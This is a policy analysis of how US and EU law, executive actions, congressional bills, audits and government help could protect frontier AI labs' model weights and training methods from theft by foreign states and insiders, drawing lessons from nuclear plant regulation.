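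| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, fines and the power to suspend operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal agencies buy from developers that outside assessors have checked | Medium | Medium | Medium |
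| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and publishes a list of companies that pass | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | The government helps with standards, intelligence and testing, and each company decides what to adopt | Low | Low | Light |

Only the mandatory standards get a rating that includes defence against states. Under them, a developer would register each high-risk model, and the regulator would assign the model a tier based on the computing power used to train it. The developer would then submit a security plan, report its risks every quarter and let government hackers test its defences.

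These ratings are informed opinions. Little public data exists on how secure companies are under each regime, so the researchers could not tell which regime worked best. They also rated an idealised version of each option, but a real law might have a small budget.

Their case studies are more useful for showing how regulatory regimes fail. The electricity industry's standards body could not compel companies to follow its standards until Congress acted in 2005, and some did not fully follow them. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60 to cover more than a million organisations. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for over a decade, and its power to enforce the programme expired in 2023.

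An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so even 60 investigators would mean about 12 per lab.

Security requirements in federal contracts are a weaker tool than a law, because a lab that found them too strict could stop selling to the government. They would also tend to focus on finished products, while spies may prefer to steal models that haven't been released. Industry certification works best where some companies can punish others. Card networks can fine or cut off a merchant with careless security, but no frontier lab has that power over a rival.

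### What nuclear power plants can teach AI labs

Nuclear power is a good test of RAND's strictest option, because an attack on one plant could harm far more people than the owner's customers and shareholders. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the regulator can stop the business. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators were sleeping on duty.

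The NRC defines the attackers a plant must be able to stop. Its "design basis threat" includes a violent assault by a well-trained group with inside help, a vehicle bomb and a cyberattack. The details are kept from the public. The operator writes a plan to meet that threat, and the NRC reviews it. At least once every three years, mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The law also lets operators check employees against FBI records. Between exercises, operators report security events, and according to Mitch and colleagues, the NRC focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious ones.

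Mock attacks on nuclear plants found problems that reviews of security plans had missed. In the 1990s, they exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, even though the operators knew the date in advance. But the system can still miss obvious problems. In 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a letter saying that security guards at the Peach Bottom plant were sleeping on duty. It passed the letter to the company and took no further action until a guard's video of his sleeping colleagues reached a television station.

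A 1967 rule exempts nuclear plant owners from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. Owners must stop the attackers described in the design basis threat, and the armed forces are responsible for hostile states. AI labs currently choose for themselves which attackers to plan for, and no agency has accepted responsibility for the rest.

A regulator could draw a similar line for AI, for instance by making labs responsible for defending against attacks up to routine state operations (OC4) and the government responsible for top-priority ones (OC5). This division would be harder to put into practice than it is for reactors. Counterintelligence officers would need to know a good deal about a lab's staff and networks to protect its secrets, whereas an air force can defend a reactor from outside the fence. A lab also can't detect theft by taking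 inventory, as a reactor operator can with fuel, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

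The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. Under the final wording, a company could still argue that it doesn't yet expect a state to attack, but that would be hard to defend for a lab whose staff have warned investors about pressure from governments.

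Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Anthropic's signature is in tension with its security policy, which excludes insiders with access to the weights from its scope. The company has measures against insiders, so it may still comply, but the Commission would have to decide whether they are enough.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a level of security or mention nation-states. A company could therefore comply while promising little, though it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it broke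 the promises it made.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks. Publication helps the public judge a company's plans for testing its models, but it is less useful for judging defences against espionage, because a company has good reason to withhold the details that would show whether those defences work.

The EU code and SB 53 also differ on what a company must report after a theft. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, that part of the law would not require the lab to tell California. A one-sentence amendment removing the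 death-or-injury condition for stolen weights would close this loophole at almost no cost.

Both texts mainly cover models and their weights, so neither does much to protect training methods. The intruders who got into OpenAI in July 2026 reached a code repository that contained no weights.

Congress has taken a different route, through defence spending. According to Tech Policy Press, the defence authorisation act for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for AI suppliers. The requirements must cover insider threats, tampering and theft, and should be strictest for the most capable systems. Another section directs the NSA to prepare guidance on protecting AI from theft by states. That guidance is not binding, and the Pentagon's requirements can apply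 to a lab only through a contract. The act also suggests building on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, but the Pentagon suspended that scheme's outside assessments in July 2026.

### What the White House has arranged

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not assign any agency to secure the labs or impose any duty on the labs themselves. Most of it concerns defending government and other important networks against hackers who use AI.

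The order also created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access, according to Fortune (2026). If so, this is the closest thing to a federal arrangement for guarding an unreleased model. But these protections would last at most 30 days, and a lab may have been using the model internally for much longer. Fortune also reported that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the details.

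On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The controls concern dangerous abilities and models that break into systems on their own. Mascellino mentions no promise to protect the models from theft.

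The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", but the text allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

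It would be simple to add theft to the auditors' instructions while the companies are still choosing them.

### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no requirement to protect models from theft, so the proposals' value against spies would depend on how a regulator used its other powers.

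| Proposal | Main mechanism | How it could help against theft |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but no binding federal safety standards | Auditors could check a lab's security as well as its models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could make good security a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, and binding safety standards | Evaluators would see models before the lab used them internally |

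A state would gain most from stealing a model during the months when only the lab has it, but MONITOR's approval before release would come at the end of that period. The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earlier, but its evaluators would add to the number of people with access to secret models. They would improve security only if they were better vetted than the lab's staff.

SAFE is also the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Its greatest weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce any proposal that hasn't passed by early January.

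As recently as June, a draft of the FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could require protection against theft even if Congress did not.

### Help that only a government can give

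More spending would do little to fix some of the labs' worst weaknesses. For example, a lab can't search intelligence files or find out whether a foreign recruiter has also approached its competitors. RAND's voluntary option gets low ratings because companies could ignore it, but some kinds of government help could still do more than a weak law.

**Threat briefings.** The plan Sella Nevo wrote for the Institute for Progress calls for regular and emergency intelligence reports on attempts to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. It would also speed up security clearances for company employees who need to read them. A briefing might warn a lab that a foreign service was posing as a recruitment agency, which network monitoring would not reveal. Briefings would help most against OC4 and OC5 attackers and could begin within months for employees who already have clearances.

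Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that its six member companies already share information about threats and vulnerabilities. xAI is not a member. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) prefers strengthening existing information-sharing channels to creating new ones, and he asks for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. Companies also want to know whether the public could obtain information they voluntarily give the government. An agency could answer most of these requests without waiting for Congress.

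A classified warning is of limited use if the recipient can't share it. An engineer without a clearance may have to change a system without knowing why, and an agency may withhold the most useful detail to protect its source.

**Government testers.** Nevo's plan would have the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and real employees' logins. The companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly. These tests could go beyond what hired testers may legally do.

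Testing five labs every quarter would mean 20 exercises a year. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount somewhat more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so 20 exercises at that level would use up to a fifth of its capacity. A realistic programme would probably be smaller or less frequent. Three months is also too short to imitate a state that spends years placing someone in a job.

The legal difficulties are serious too. A company can consent to an attack on its own computers, but it can't consent for an employee whom the testers want to follow home or threaten. The law also bars the CIA from "internal security functions" in the United States, so the FBI might be a better choice for tests that involve people. Pilot tests of networks and buildings could start in 2027 with willing companies, and the harder questions about tests that involve people could be settled later.

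**Vetting.** The plan assigns CISA and the agency that vets defence contractors to design checks for AI staff with sensitive access. It notes that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. The checks would make it harder to plant an employee with a false history, but would be less effective against someone a foreign service recruits later, unless they continued after hiring. Fuchs and Snowden both had clearances, so a lab would still need to limit what each person could access.

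The scheme should start with the people who work directly with the weights. RAND would limit that group to 50 people per lab at SL3, so five labs would need only about 250 of the strictest checks at first. Extending those checks to everyone who knows a valuable training method could mean vetting thousands of people, many of them foreign citizens whose records the US government can't easily obtain.

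### Who should audit the labs

Regulators, customers and investors currently depend on what the labs tell them about their security. That arrangement has worked poorly in the United States. Defence contractors once vouched for their own protection of sensitive data, but Mitch and colleagues report that when Pentagon auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing multifactor authentication and weak handling of known vulnerabilities. Health organisations did no better when the government began checking them without waiting for a complaint.

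Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of whole companies. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is information security, including theft of a model. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

- **AAL-1**, the best current practice, is a limited examination of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company provides.
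- **AAL-2** gives auditors more private information, covers the company more broadly and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would rely on still fewer assumptions. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

Security audits require access that would attract spies. An attacker could use a full report on a lab's weaknesses to decide where to begin, and copies might go to directors, executives and regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a lab. They propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop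 around for a lenient firm.

Those safeguards matter because the company usually pays its own auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are so few labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. They could also use classified information about how attackers work. The main obstacle is staffing, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would need enough people to keep up with every major release.

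For the next year or two, private auditors look like the only practical choice, since the companies are already hiring them. They could check whether access to model weights really requires two people's approval and how many employees can read the main code repository. These checks would expose the lapses that let criminals in and that states can exploit without using their more advanced methods.

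### A national effort to reach SL5

Nevo's plan is the most complete public proposal for getting American labs to SL5. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate it.

| Part | Main tasks | Agencies with leading roles |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the programs AI companies depend on, then rewrite or mathematically verify the critical ones | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
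| Hardware | Release government anti-tampering technology, fund secure chips, trace suppliers and shipping routes | Commerce Department, DARPA, National Science Foundation |
| People | Vet staff, control access, protect employees from threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, build small pilot sites, then construct full-scale secure data centres | Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI |
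| Operations | Test defences with government attackers, share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

The only sum in the plan is the "tens of billions" for full-scale data centres. The other four parts have no budget, so it is hard to say whether Congress should fund all five at once.

Much of the work would be useful even if the data centres never opened. Anti-tampering technology that the government has not shared could make ordinary AI chips harder to attack, and secure software would help at every level of RAND's scale. According to the plan, each measure would be worth pursuing separately. I think this is the plan's strongest feature, because a programme with so many agencies could easily stall over who was in charge.

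The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended technical standards for high-security AI data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. Building these data centres would give engineers experience, but it wouldn't protect models that companies train elsewhere.

In Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale sites and public-private partnerships would run them. The Energy Department's national laboratories have a similar arrangement at sites such as Los Alamos, which the government owns and a contractor operates. Companies could still design and sell models, but the most sensitive work would happen in a federal building.

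Others want the state to take a larger role. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Gladstone's founders have also proposed a national project. Government control could solve some security problems, since officials could clear staff, classify methods and combine the labs' defences. It would also put more of the country's AI secrets within reach of one disloyal employee, and the original Manhattan Project failed to keep out Soviet spies. Housing several separate companies in government-owned buildings would provide many of the same benefits without bringing all the research together.

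The next table gives rough estimates of when each measure could begin to help if work started in early 2027.

| Measure | Weakness it would address | Attackers it would hinder most | Earliest useful date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Each lab sees only the attempts on itself | OC4 and OC5 | Mid-2027 |
| Private audits | Outsiders can't confirm that basic measures exist | OC1 to OC3 | Late 2027 |
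| Tests by government attackers | Hired testers can't legally imitate spies | OC4 | Late 2027 for volunteers |
| Government vetting | Labs can't search official records | Planted insiders, OC3 to OC4 | 2028, if Congress changes the law |
| Mandatory standards | Competition discourages spending | Up to OC4 | 2029, with an 18-month delay |
| SL5 data centres | No existing site can resist a top-priority operation | OC5 | 2029 or 2030 |

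If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, labs would have to rely on briefings, tests and whatever they had built themselves. Lawmakers should also write emergency powers carefully, because a government without a secure building ready might be tempted to halt a project or take it over.

### Burden on small firms

Fixed security costs weigh most on companies with little revenue. A leading lab could pay $100 million a year for an SL4 security team, but a start-up could not. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

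Lawmakers have mostly addressed this with size thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). ArcaMax reported that the June draft of its predecessor required safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

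Revenue is a poor guide to which labs spies might target. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. Anthropic's proposal to count research spending as well as revenue would cover a rich start-up. Computing thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, developers could reproduce a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 with an eighth of that two years later, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. Regulators would therefore need to review any computing threshold often.

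Small firms with valuable secrets also need help more than large ones do. A government could subsidise space for them in a secure data centre, which would cost less than requiring each firm to build its own.

### Rules that reward paperwork

A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise. Their example of a badly fitting rule is one that requires a perimeter fence for a university building containing dangerous chemicals. A fence would make no sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on the building would be more useful. AI labs change much faster than campuses, so a detailed list of controls could be out of date before a regulator finished writing it.

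Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want competing private verifiers instead of fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, said that "freezing them in place won't work", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But a verifier that competes for clients has a reason to be quick and agreeable. Card payments show the risk, as researchers found that some of the scanners used to certify shops missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses still got certificates.

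A better approach may be to follow the model of nuclear regulation. The regulator could specify the attacker and the result it wants, let each lab choose its defences, and then send people to try to get in. A few fixed rules would still make sense where labs have no good reason to differ, such as requiring multifactor login or two approvals for copying weights. It would also help if audit findings expired when the system changed, as Brundage and colleagues propose, because a certificate issued in January may no longer describe the lab's network in June.

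### State control over research

A government that protects a secret usually gains some say over who may learn it. The United States can already order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and more than 6,000 such orders were in force in 2024. The Atomic Energy Act restricts some information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private work. If Congress applied the same rule to AI training methods, researchers could break the law by publishing discoveries they made without government funding.

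The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Many safety researchers would welcome this power, but officials could misuse it to favour one company or slow down a critic. Executive review also has a secrecy problem, since the director of the NSA already decides which models are covered by a test that the public can't see.

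Supporters can reply that most of the measures in this section don't require classification. A civilian regulator can order a company to guard its model weights without deciding what its researchers may publish, much as a bank regulator can require strong vaults without choosing the bank's customers. Congress could write that limit on the regulator into the law, along with a right of appeal to the courts and protection for employees who report weak security.

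The separation is harder to maintain for algorithmic insights. To protect an idea, someone has to decide whether it is sensitive and who needs to know it. Companies would tend to keep secret what is commercially valuable, while officials would tend to keep secret whatever might help China. Neither has much reason to consider university researchers who could use the idea to make models safer.
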